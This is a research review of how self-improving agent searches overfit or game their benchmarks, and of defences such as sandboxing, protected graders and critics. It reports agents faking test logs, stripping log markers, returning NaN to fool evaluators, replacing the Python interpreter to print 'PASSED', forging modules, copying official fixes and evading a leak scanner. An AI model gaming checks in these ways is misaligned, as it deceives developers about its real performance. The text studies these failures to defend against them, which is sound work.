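The clearest published examples of task-specific logic come from *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own harness search with several earlier ones. Its main benchmark, SecRepoBench, hides a region of code in a real C or C++ project. The agent has to fill the gap so that the project's tests pass and a known exploit no longer works. The search set had 30 tasks.

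On these tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly produced agents whose code was tailored to the search set's typical bugs. One agent assumed that every task involved a read past the end of a buffer, reached through the UTF-8 decoding code, and based every repair on that assumption. Another had a fixed sequence of fixes for writes past the end of a buffer. A third assumed that the program always allocated one particular kind of text buffer slightly too small. Each assumption held often enough on the search tasks for the search to keep the agent.

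The share of search tasks on which the exploit failed rose from 56.7% to 76.7%, or six more of the 30 tasks. On 30 held-out tasks with the same families of crash, the evolved agent scored 66.7%, the same as the starting harness. On another 30 with unfamiliar crash types, both scored 46.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on unfamiliar crashes to the hard-coded assumptions. That is plausible, but they did not remove the assumptions and rerun the agents, and lucky selection could explain part of the difference.

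The logs from the proposer's own evaluation were enough for this, without an answer key. A crash log shows what kind of memory error occurred and in which function, so the common types are obvious after a few dozen logs.

A text search for task names would have missed all three assumptions, because they refer to types of bug and not to tasks. Yu and colleagues also wrote eleven bad edits of their own, to test a screen, and sorted them by how visible the specificity is. Four contain a literal giveaway:

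- a list of task identifiers that triggers special code
- the name of a crash type from the search set, written into a prompt
- a repair recipe that applies only when the file path contains "libpng", the name of one project
- a skill file that mentions particular search tasks

A search for task names finds the first and last of these four edits, and a longer word list that includes projects and crash types finds all four. Other edits contain no telltale string. One branches on a combination of file extension and crash type that occurs only in the search set. Another reacts to an exit code specific to the test environment instead of checking whether the repair worked. The rest are general-sounding policies, such as a rule of thumb that holds for the search set's mix of crashes but not elsewhere.

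Word searches also raise false alarms. For comparison, Yu and colleagues wrote harmless edits that look suspicious, including a tool that is named after the benchmark but would work anywhere, and a general-purpose check with a comment above it that mentions SecRepoBench.

### Stored questions and answers

A harness with a notes file or a collection of skills can leak answers without a task-specific branch in its code. The proposer can store a failed question with the right answer, and the agent will find it the next time the question comes up. Giving a model solved examples is ordinary practice and is fine when the examples come from tasks that do not count towards the score, but in a search loop the same tasks supply both the examples and the score. If a notes file held the answers to ten of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the incumbent always failed those ten, the score would rise by 11.2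 points and the agent would be no better at anything else.

Answers usually leak through failure reports. A failed unit test commonly prints the expected value next to the one it received, and the proposer in Harmony Harness sees samples of failing tests, compiler errors and crash traces. Before each edit, a model also writes a diagnosis of one to three concrete failures, giving the task identifier, symptom, direct cause and evidence for each. The system checks that the evidence includes a quotation of at least 24 characters from the records. This stops the model from inventing evidence, but it also puts task-specific text in front of the model that writes the edit. Every new skill must include a worked example, and the easiest source for one is the failure just diagnosed.

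A stored answer can also take the form of a general instruction that no longer mentions the original question. Yu and colleagues forbid skills that set a default behaviour with an exception, such as telling the agent to return 200, the web's status code for success, unless the specification says otherwise. In one of their runs, a skill of this kind fixed the task it was meant for but broke two unrelated ones. Those failures exposed the problem, which the score would not have revealed if the default had happened to suit the rest of the search set.

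Comparing the edited code with the text of the search tasks will find a stored question if the proposer copied its wording. It may miss a paraphrase, and a bare default such as "return 200" contains no question wording to match.

### Content fitted to the grader

Some evolved harnesses don't refer to any task but are fitted to how the benchmark is scored. Xia and colleagues read the final harnesses that several methods evolved on Harvey LAB, the legal-work benchmark they used as a search set. Each task supplies a folder of documents and asks for one or more finished files. A grading model checks each file against 20 to 100 criteria, one at a time, and the score is the share of all criteria met. A missing file fails every criterion it was supposed to meet.

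The harness from Meta-Harness had gained a compulsory 730-word work method, which the agent received as a standing system message. The message first states that a strict item-by-item rubric decides the grade and that only the file counts. It then instructs the agent to fill in a grid with one row per item and columns for the citation, controlling rule, severity, consequence and recommended fix. This method suits grading in which a model checks each criterion separately. Each additional point the file covers is another chance to earn a mark, and a document long enough to make a reader impatient loses no marks unless a criterion asks for brevity.

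Test-Time Harness Evolution (TTHE) keeps several candidate harnesses and has a model choose among them. It accumulated ten blocks of instructions totalling about 8,500 words. The harness exempts these blocks from the summarizing that normally shortens an agent's context, so all of them stay in context throughout every task. Two of the blocks, about 1,000 words together, apply only when the requested file is a redline or another version with tracked changes. Lawyers produce such files constantly, but in most other office work the two blocks never apply and still take up context.

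| Final harness | Search tasks | 40 held-out legal tasks | Average of three other office-work benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the first two harnesses fitted the scorer and the type of document, but the differences in the last column are small. The 95% intervals for RRSI's own gains on the three outside benchmarks are between 4.5 and 6.1 points wide. If the comparisons for the other methods are about as precise, the interval for an average of the three would be roughly ±1.5 points. Meta-Harness's gain of 0.9 is within that range, and TTHE's loss of 1.7 is just outside it. Nobody removed the suspect blocks and measured again, so the link between their text and the scores is inferred only from reading them.

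RRSI's final harness is also closer in kind to Meta-Harness's than the comparison suggests. It has one re-check of coverage and depth, which resembles the grid from Meta-Harness, and three small programs that read the finished file back to the agent. These programs report, for example, that a figure from the source documents appears in none of the written files. They contain no legal terms or references to a rubric, and a missing figure is a defect in almost any report.

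Xia and colleagues do not trace how the proposer in Meta-Harness learned about the rubric, but a record of which criteria a file had met would have been enough for it to do so. They state that the earlier methods' harnesses would pass a check for hard-coded task names. Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark would not expose the rubric-specific content either, because the same grader scores those tasks.

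### Programs that satisfy the measure but not its purpose

In the examples so far, the agent does the task being graded, but with unfair or unhelpful guidance. A program can also get a full score for work that fails at its purpose, as happened with GenProg's deletions.

Yu and colleagues report an extreme case from a variant of their system. They let the proposer read the grader's raw error output and accepted any candidate whose pass rate on the functional tests did not fall. On the 30 search tasks, the starting harness had produced code that both worked and resisted the exploit 46.7% of the time. The variant's measured rate was 100%, but when they read the agent's attempts, they found that the code was not secure. The proposer had not tampered with the grading files, which the system restored after every edit.

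The grader ran a real exploit each time, and the exploit did fail, but one exploit tests only one way of attacking a flaw. Suppose a program crashes on any image wider than 65,535 pixels, and the exploit uses an image 70,000 pixels wide. A patch that rejects only that width stops the exploit, but the program still crashes on an image 70,001 pixels wide. Yu and colleagues do not describe the insecure code, so their variant may have worked differently. They also give no held-out score for it, although they say that none of its security carried over.

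They blame the acceptance rule, which used scores on the same tasks that the proposer was optimizing against. The experiment cannot establish this, because the variant differed from the standard system in both the rule and the raw error output. The rule used only functionality scores, so it did not favor candidates with better security scores. The raw output may well have mattered more for security, since it could show the proposer how each exploit failed or succeeded.

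*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a simpler trick that AlphaEvolve's users have seen, in which a generated program sometimes returns a value of an unexpected type and the evaluation function gives it a high score. The program cannot modify that function, but it can exploit whatever the function fails to check. In many programming languages, every greater-than or less-than comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, which creates a similar loophole. An evaluator that rejects a packing when any distance between two circles is less than the minimum would accept one whose distances are all "not a number". The language model need not have planned this, because a program that returns such a value by accident also gets a high score, and the loop then builds on it.

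The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise found agents that printed convincing logs of tests they had never run.

A list of task names doesn't help with any of this. In the Harmony Harness variant, even a careful reader of the diff could miss the problem, because the agent writes the insecure code during a task and the harness itself may not contain it. Yu and colleagues found it by reading the agent's attempts.

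### Answers in repository history and on the web

A model can also find an answer that nobody included in its feedback. Repair tasks like those in SWE-bench come from public projects, so the real fix is in the project's later history and usually on GitHub too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured how often a coding agent looks in these places. They studied reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights instead of its harness, but used the same kind of tasks. An automated reviewer classified the agent's behaviour in attempts at the training tasks, of which the agent solved 60.0% overall.

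| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Success rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitted the patch to tests it could see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looked up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last behaviour goes with a much higher success rate. The Qwen Team had already deleted later commits (saved changes) from the histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not require it, so agents had little left to find in the histories. The rates also do not show cause and effect, because an agent stuck on a hard task may be more likely to search old commits, which would make searching look less useful than it is.

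In a harness search, an edit could give the agent access to answers without containing any itself. For example, it could tell the agent to look for the project's published fix before starting, and the agent could then find the solution to every task whose fix it could reach. Someone reading the diff would recognize the problem at once, but searching the diff for task names or expected outputs would not reveal it, and the gain would persist on held-out tasks from the same source.

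Faulty tests increase the incentive to copy answers into the harness. The Qwen Team found tests that accept only the exact output of the original code, including its spelling mistakes. An agent that does the task properly will fail such a test unless it knows the expected string. Unclear instructions, or tests that did not match the instructions, were much more common among tasks that an earlier model never solved. A harness proposer concentrates on tasks the incumbent keeps failing, so it is likely to put a lot of effort into broken ones. For some of those, copying the expected string into the harness may be the only edit that raises the score.

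### Where adaptation to a domain ends

Every useful harness contains some task-specific knowledge. A harness for repairing C programs should include instructions for compiling them, and one for drafting contracts should explain what a redline is. Developers disagree about how much of this knowledge a search may add before its gains stop counting as improvement.

In Yu and colleagues' system, a model decides before each edit whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working. If it could, the edit goes into the general part of the harness, and the code must obtain the fact at run time, for instance by looking up which port a server uses instead of assuming a number. If the fact is a fixed rule of the grader or of how the agent submits its work, the edit goes into a separate folder for that benchmark. Edits there may be as specific as necessary, as long as each file is labeled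 with the benchmark it serves. The system leaves that folder out when the agent runs on a different benchmark.

Another operation, called *generalize*, corrects code that was placed in the wrong part. It can move a useful procedure into the general part after replacing its benchmark-specific facts with steps that look them up, or move an unavoidable constant out of the general part. In a small test, adding this operation raised the best score from 83.3% to 100% in one configuration and from 66.7% to 83.3% in another. The test used only six tasks, so each gain amounts to a single task.

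This rule would allow an instruction telling the agent that only the finished file counts, as long as the instruction stayed in the legal benchmark's folder. Xia and colleagues cite that instruction as evidence of overfitting, and RRSI rejects edits with logic specific to the search benchmark wherever they would be stored. Yu and colleagues accept a specialized agent as long as they can separate the specialized part from the rest, while Xia and colleagues want a search on one benchmark to produce a harness that is better at other work too.

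Specialization can be reasonable. A law office that mostly produces redlines would benefit from TTHE's two blocks about tracked changes, even though they are useless to an accountant. Engineers often add such instructions by hand. Text about the grader is harder to justify, because no client reads a contract one criterion at a time. A useful test is whether an instruction would still help if the grader changed but the work stayed the same. The grid's columns for severity and recommended fix probably would, but the warning about a strict rubric probably would not.

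Tuned numbers are harder to classify. Yu and colleagues' examples of bad edits include a retry limit set to the value that gives the highest search score. Their examples of harmless edits include a general retry policy whose default value also came from the search set. The same line of code could fit both descriptions. They label the first as overfitting by inspection and recommend checking the second on held-out tasks, where an overfitted edit should lose its advantage.

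Such a check depends on which tasks the developers choose. Meta-Harness's legal harness gained much less on the three outside benchmarks than on the held-out legal tasks, so a law firm would judge it more favorably than a company that wants a general office assistant would.

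## How one inflated score misdirects the rest of the search

When a finished program contains the answers to five benchmark tasks, the error in its score is limited to those five tasks. In a search loop, the answers also affect later versions. The loop may choose the program as a parent, judge later candidates against its inflated score, or record the change that added the answers as a success. Later candidates may also copy the answers.

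### Choosing a false leader as a parent

In a hypothetical archive of ten versions, nine score 0.50, and the tenth is no better but scores 0.70 because it contains leaked answers. A loop that branches from the top scorer will select the tenth every time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine spreads its choices more widely. Zhang and colleagues give each version a weight,

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

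where $\alpha_i$ is the version's score and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If none of the ten versions has children, the false leader weighs 0.88 and each of the others 0.50. Its chance is $0.88/(9\times0.50+0.88)$, or 16.4%, where an honest score would have given it 10%.

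The same false lead raises a version's chance of being selected by more when scores are low. If nine versions score 0.20 and one is falsely scored at 0.40, that one has a 39% chance of being selected. The system's run on SWE-bench started from an agent that solved 20% of the tasks, so an inflated score would have had the most influence in the early rounds.

The second factor lowers a version's weight as it gains working children, but the inflated version's children inherit the leaked answers and enter the archive with weights of their own. The table below assumes that each child also scores 0.70 and that the nine uncontaminated versions have no children.

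| Children of the false leader | Chance of choosing the leader | Chance of choosing the leader or one of its children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 38.9% |

By the last row, four of the thirteen versions contain the answers, so even a uniform random draw would pick one of them 31% of the time. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a similar rule that favours versions with high scores and few working children.

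OpenEvolve's standard settings give a false leader more weight because they draw 70% of parents from the top 20% of programs by score. In the archive of ten, that group is two versions, so the false leader's chance of being picked as a parent is 35%. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used these settings in Vesper, a system that evolves algorithms. Vesper limits each of its islands to five programs, so the top 20% of a full island is a single program.

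Branching from a range of versions does not seem to hold the search back. On Polyglot, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always branched from the top scorer reached 30.0%, while three runs with the weighted rule averaged 40.7%. But the weighted rule protects only the search. When someone has to pick one version to use at the end, the false leader still has the highest score.

The effect of a false lead on later versions depends on whether they inherit it. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the SWE-bench run, for each point by which one parent outscored another, its children scored 0.65 points higher on average, so the children inherited most of a measured lead. Unlike a lead due to luck, a lead due to a leaked answer passes to children until an edit removes the answer.

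The same analysis includes a simulation of the run in which edits helped and hurt equally on average. Selection alone raised the median best score to 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. The simulation took its settings from that run, so it shows only that selection could have produced the gain by itself. If selection did produce most of the gain, errors in the scores it relied on were a serious problem.

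### A higher bar for clean candidates

A loop with a single incumbent also compares later candidates against the best score. In the earlier example, the incumbent passes 132 of 178 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 74.2%. Suppose it always fails five of the 89 tasks, and a candidate stores the answers to those five. The candidate passes 142 attempts, or 79.8%, and becomes the incumbent.

In RRSI, Xia and colleagues set the floor three passes below the best score so far, so it is now 139 passes, or 78.1%. The loop therefore rejects a clean candidate that raises the original program to 137 passes, or 77.0%. That gain is larger than the noise band, and the candidate would have qualified before the inflated score, provided it did not use too many extra tokens.

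Most candidates will contain the five stored answers, because the proposer edits the current incumbent. A candidate that makes a genuine improvement worth five passes would normally keep those answers and score 147, well above the floor. The higher floor therefore mainly blocks candidates without the answers, including any that delete them. Deleting the answers alone lowers the score to 132 passes, so a candidate that deletes them would also have to add at least seven genuine passes to be accepted.

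RRSI has a pruning rule that can conflict with this floor. If edits to a component have brought no measured gain in the last few rounds (four in the coding run), the loop lists the component for deletion. If the answers are in a memory file whose last measured gain was the false one, then after four more rounds the loop would prompt the proposer to remove the file, but would reject any candidate that did so without making up the lost passes. The recorded best score never goes down, so later rounds would face the same conflict.

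The false gain also permits extra computing. RRSI's token limit allows a candidate with ten additional passes to use up to 260% more tokens than the incumbent. A program that stored five answers could use three and a half times as many tokens as before and stay within that limit.

A lucky score raises the floor in a different way, because it also blocks the program's own descendants. If a candidate no better than the incumbent happens to pass 136 attempts, the floor rises to 133. An exact copy of that candidate would then average one pass below the floor.

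### False credit in the edit history

Some loops give the proposer a record of what earlier edits achieved. In RRSI, each entry lists the component changed, the idea behind the edit, the diff, the changes in score and cost, and whether the loop accepted the candidate. Xia and colleagues keep this record so that the proposer doesn't waste rounds on ideas that have already failed.

The history records a candidate's measured gain for each edit in it. Early in the coding run, a candidate can combine up to four edits. If one of them stores the five answers and the other three do nothing useful, all four still get a recorded gain of 5.6 points. The proposer may then extend the three useless changes. The limit falls to one edit per candidate by the end of the run, which makes later entries clearer but does not correct the early ones.

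A version barred from becoming a parent stays in the search's record of earlier versions. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou et al., 2026) describes a system in which a model compares many earlier versions' attempts at the same task before the proposer edits one of them. The comparison includes versions that are ineligible as parents. If one version passed because its notes contained the answer, the model could attribute the success to the notes. In a separate step, the same model checks each explanation against the parent's code and might notice the problem. The paper reports no such case.

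Their results also show that a loop might solve fewer tasks if it hides the history. Their system solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, 3.2 points more than a method that used the same models and number of rounds but shared records only among the selected parents. The advantage held on tasks outside the search set. Vesper's agents could query a database of past attempts, but Ishibashi and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it in two runs per condition. The value of a shared history probably depends on how the system summarises it.

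A proposer with access to old code can also copy a stored answer directly. Vesper's agents can look up which changes produced sudden gains on other islands, and the proposer in Meta-Harness can open the source of any earlier candidate. Either could copy the answer into a program that does not descend from the one where it first appeared. Vesper also copies top-scoring programs to neighbouring islands at regular intervals, so deleting the original program can leave copies in place.

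### Flagged edits in the ancestry of real agents

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for bad edits in the public records of five systems and traced them to the best agents. They define tampering broadly, as a change that breaks one of seven obligations, including measuring what the harness claims to measure, recording results accurately and staying within permitted access. Their opening example is a two-line edit that replaces the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

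GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, read the changes from each iteration of five systems and listed its findings. The systems were the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents, ADAS (which writes new agent designs), AFlow (which searches for workflows) and ScientistOne (whose research agents edit their workspace but not their own harness).

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in the best agent's ancestry |
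|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | records do not show ancestry |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 to 100 iterations, and their final agents still contained some findings from the first ten. The other traceable runs lasted at most 20 iterations and accumulated little. Several of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their ancestry.

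These figures do not show that tampering helped an agent win. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so three average edits would contain about 3.5 findings, and the best agents may have no more than the rest. Wang and colleagues do not give the same count for losing agents, which would be needed to check this. They also don't measure how much each finding changed the score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned recording, such as changes to logs. These logs don't affect the score, which the benchmark's own tests decide. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, where a false score is a more direct risk.

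The percentages are also uncertain because one model, Luna, did all the auditing. On planted examples, Luna found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of their harmless counterparts. If these false alarms were independent, a change with ten harmless edits would produce at least one 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, since the counterparts were meant to resemble the bad edits, but the share of iterations with a finding is probably still less reliable than it looks.

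The timing of the real findings is a concern for the search, however many there are. A loop that accepted a bad edit in its first ten iterations ran for 70 or more iterations with that edit in the archive, where it could affect which parents were chosen and be passed on to new versions.

### Checking before scoring, after scoring or after the search

A check before scoring blocks all four routes for any bad edit it catches. RRSI does this with a critic, a language model that reads each diff and can reject the candidate before the loop runs it on the search set. Xia and colleagues argue that a leaking candidate then never receives the inflated score that could draw later rounds toward it. On Terminal-Bench, rejecting a candidate also avoids the 178 attempts needed to score it. However, the check requires a model call for every candidate, and a false alarm discards a legitimate candidate before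 the loop has scored it.

A check after scoring could also stop the candidate from becoming the incumbent or raising the floor. In RRSI, however, checking before scoring is safer because the edit history includes every scored candidate, even rejected ones. If the loop rejected the candidate after scoring, its diff would stay in the history beside a gain of 5.6 points. If the loop also deleted that entry, the later check would be nearly as protective. It might also need fewer model calls, since it would run only on candidates about to be accepted. In RRSI's run on legal tasks, the loop evaluated 32 candidates and accepted four edits.

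Vesper checks candidates after scoring them and before adding them to the database from which it draws parents. Ishibashi and colleagues reason that a single program that exploits the scoring function could otherwise dominate parent choice and make the rest of the search meaningless. They ran Vesper with and without this check, using the same token budget, on a problem where the program must pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The circles' areas cannot add up to more than 1, so no valid sum can exceed 2.88.

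| Model (without the database of past attempts) | Check | Programs generated per run | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | on | 338 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | off | 452 | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | on | 101 | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | off | 110 | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, the search still found an equally good valid program despite false scores in the billions. The check used part of the budget, so the search could try about a quarter fewer programs. With the cheaper model, the check found no exploits and the result was slightly worse. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check improved results for the stronger model, but their best scores do not show an improvement. When agents could also query the database, the best score was lower with the check (2.63110) than without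 it (2.63599).

This is a weak test of the general argument. There were two runs per condition, and the best scores are close to the record for the problem, leaving little room for a difference. Vesper also keeps five islands and draws 30% of parents from lower-scoring programs, so lineages without inflated scores could survive. A sum of 10 billion is easy to recognise, and for the runs without a check, the researchers discarded every score above 3 afterwards. By contrast, the gains from a harness that has memorised five tasks look like ordinary progress.

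Reviewing programs only after the search ends takes the least work, because someone has to read only the best program and its ancestors. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to stop a model from inventing the results of tool calls. The agent's code put markers in the log around real tool calls, and the scoring function counted any markers in the model's own text as a sign of an invented call. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits by removing the markers from the log. The highest legitimate score was 1.67. The researchers found the trick when they examined the change, so they did not mistake it for a solution.

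A late check can correct the claim about the final program but cannot recover the rounds already run. In the raised-bar example, deleting the five answers returns the program to 74.2%, and the clean candidate at 77.0% is lost unless the loop saved its code. A search with an archive can restart from the last clean ancestor, but if the bad edit dates from the first ten iterations, this means repeating most of the run. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench. The developers would also have to reset the recorded best score and correct the edit history. Otherwise, new candidates would still have to beat the inflated score, and the restarted search would still use the misleading entries.

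### What early screening leaves in place

RRSI's early check keeps a bad score from misdirecting the proposer, but the failed tasks can still lead it back to the same kind of edit. After the critic rejects a candidate that stored the answers to five tasks, the incumbent still fails those tasks, and the next proposal starts from an analysis of the same failures. The edit history omits candidates that were never scored, so the proposer can't learn from it that the critic rejected the idea, and may write a similar edit in different words. If the critic caught 90% of such edits and its mistakes were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts got past it.

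Xia and colleagues' coding run cannot show how often this happens. The critic screened 38 candidates and rejected only one outright, for changing a different component from the one it declared. The proposer may have written no leaked answers, or the critic may have missed some.

An experiment by He shows that feedback can lead a model to store an answer in its instructions even when no earlier score encouraged it. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, was given one question it had failed and the correct answer, and it rewrote its own instructions. Across 27 usable revisions of a clean set of instructions, the model solved the question it had been shown 51.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the other questions it had failed. One revision included the text "Answer: 11", although the prompt had told the model not to mention the problem or its answer.

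The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs do not show the same effect. Of 145 usable edits, 12 fixed the task that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of task made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points. In that system, the model that diagnoses a failure is told to suggest a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code is not shown the failure. The small model was given both the question and its answer when it wrote the revision. This may explain why the results differ, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

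## Keeping answers and graders out of reach

Access limits can stop a proposer from copying a password out of a log and stop an agent from raising its score by editing a grading script, so nobody has to judge whether a particular edit is honest. Developers have to set these limits on reading, writing and access to the place where the grader runs.

### Different access for the proposer and the agent

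The proposer needs to know why an attempt failed, but the agent attempting the task should be given only the task. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sandboxes to enforce this difference. It measures how well language models can improve a minimal harness. Each model acts as the proposer and can request up to 20 evaluations on a search set of 160 tasks, which come from five public benchmarks and include web research and office work.

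The proposer may read the expected answers to these tasks, the scores and the full record of every attempt. It also has a command line and web access. It can write only to the harness and to a scratch folder. When it requests an evaluation, the framework freezes a copy of the harness and runs each attempt in a sandbox that contains:

- the frozen copy, which the agent can read but not change
- a public version of the task, without the answer or the fields that the scorer uses
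- a fresh workspace

The agent starts each attempt in a fresh workspace and cannot reach the old records, the proposer's notes or the workspaces of other attempts. The fresh workspace matters most when the agent attempts a task several times. One of the five benchmarks, Claw-Eval, counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed. With a shared workspace, an agent that found the answer during the first attempt could leave a note for the other two.

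The scorer, the task lists and the count of evaluations stay on the host computer, outside both sandboxes, so the proposer cannot change a grade or exceed its limit of 20 evaluations. The framework holds out another 448 tasks, scores the harness on them only after freezing the final version, and never gives the proposer the results.

### Files that the search cannot change

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that try to improve machine-learning code on 18 research tasks. For each task, it lists the files an agent may edit and protects everything else, including the evaluation scripts and the data-loading code. An agent can change a file only by sending an instruction to a shared editor, which makes one language-model call and applies the resulting patch.

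Three further checks supplement the list. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, blocks patches that contain dangerous shell commands or run arbitrary code. During each run, the project's version history is read-only, so the agent's code cannot rewrite it or fake an earlier baseline. After the run, another check confirms that the protected files and the history are intact. If any check fails, the framework undoes the change and records a violation.

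Zou and colleagues overstate the protection when they claim that this makes tampering with the evaluation code architecturally impossible. A file can stay the same on disk and still behave differently when it runs. In Python, one module can replace another module's function in memory. If the edited code runs in the same process as the scoring function, it could replace that function with one that returns a perfect score, without changing any protected file. The static analyser might catch such a patch, but only if it recognises what the code does.

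In Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues give the proposer more freedom. It can rewrite any part of the harness, but each edit can write only to the folders for the component type it targets. The software that handles file access enforces this limit and reverts anything written elsewhere, so the system does not rely on the proposer following its instructions. The files that define scoring are outside the harness. The system saves the evaluator, task definitions and tests before every edit and restores them afterwards. Evaluations run in containers with no network access, and the container images never include the solutions or the held-out tasks.

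To test whether these protections were necessary, Yu and colleagues ran the search without the containers and without restoring the files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run reported 100% on every measure. They don't say how many runs they did, and they removed both protections at once, so the test doesn't show how often this happens or which protection would have been enough. It does show that the threat is real for a current model. They add that the released code for Meta-Harness has no hard constraint protecting the scoring files, so anyone who uses it has to add one.

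The harness's own self-tests also need protection. A Harmony Harness candidate must pass them before the system evaluates it, but the proposer can edit them. Since the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it, the system requires every named check in the parent version to be present in the new one. Comparing names would not reveal a check that the proposer had kept but rewritten to accept anything.

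### Closing the network and the version history

The answer may also be on the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises a benchmark of 731 repair tasks from public software projects and keeps 642 of them. The benchmark tests finished agents, but a loop that used these tasks as its search set would have the same weaknesses.

During the revision, they found that a leading model had copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some of the 114 losses could be due to chance, because an agent that passes once may fail a second time. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so most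 of the 186 passes probably depended on the leaks.

Dan and colleagues removed the later project history from the containers and now allow the sandbox to connect only to the server that runs the language model. They also turn off web tools that run outside the sandbox, since blocking the sandbox's connections would not stop them. In a comparison with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. These downloads don't prove that the agent copied the fix, but the closed network prevents them.

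Huang and colleagues cannot block network access because some of their tasks require web research. They scan what the web and shell tools return for known signs of benchmark data, such as answer keys, and give an attempt zero if protected content reached the agent. A search that finds no such content carries no penalty. Because an agent could disguise what it retrieved, they also have a model review the complete records of every proposer and agent. Of the nine models they tested as proposers, only MiniMax M3 showed attempts to evade the scanner, and they set the affected scores to zero.

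These checks depend on recognising misconduct, so they are weaker than a closed network. They also protect the held-out tasks, but all 448 come from public benchmarks, and the proposer has web access throughout the search. The framework can hide only its own copy of those tasks, not the copies already online.

### Grading in a clean copy

Even without network access, an agent can interfere with a grader that runs in the same sandbox. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its grader there and restored the test files, but not the programs that ran them. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with a scripted agent that received full marks without changing any source code. The agent replaced the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED".

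Some real agents did something similar. When the closed network kept them from fetching a fix, they instead altered the local store of Go modules (packages of code that the project depends on) or set up a local server that supplied a forged version. Neither change appears in the diff.

The revised system saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container and runs the grader there, so the altered interpreter or module store stays behind in the old sandbox. This separation would matter even more in a search loop than in a single test. Without it, a candidate harness with a setup step that replaces the interpreter would pass every search task, and would also pass the held-out tasks if the same kind of grader scored them.

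Leftover files can also hurt an honest agent's score. In some runs, compiled Python files from earlier in the attempt made the grader test the old code instead of the repaired code. In 44 other runs, an agent's edits to stored test data prevented the hidden tests from being installed. The new grader deletes or restores such files before it runs the tests.

A clean copy works well for repair tasks because the patch contains everything the agent is supposed to deliver. It is harder to use on Terminal-Bench, where the tests inspect the container the agent worked in. If the task is to configure a server, the changed system is the result, so it cannot be discarded before grading. The grader can use its own interpreter and test files, but it still has to examine a system that the agent controlled.

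A protected grader can still give a wrong score if an agent tampers with its input. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its log did not need to alter the scoring function. Developers therefore have to protect both the grader's code and the measurements it receives.

### Checking the starting files and the grader

All of these limits depend on the starting files containing no answers. A sandbox doesn't help if the answer is already in the folder that the agent receives. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* reports three scripted scans of the starting files for leaked answers.

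A script can find exact matches, such as a copy of the official patch or a test's expected output, but it is less useful when someone has described the solution in ordinary language. Dan and colleagues found an instruction that told the agent to change the error handling around one particular decryption call, the same place the official patch had changed it. They rewrote the instruction to describe only the error the program should raise. To find problems like this, they had a language model compare each instruction with the hidden tests and the official patch, and software engineers then checked every warning. The engineers repaired 18 tasks mainly because of leaked solutions, and the team removed four others. A detailed requirement can look much like a leaked solution, and they also rejected many warnings. Of 45 tasks they left unchanged because the warning was wrong, 26 had been flagged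 for leaks.

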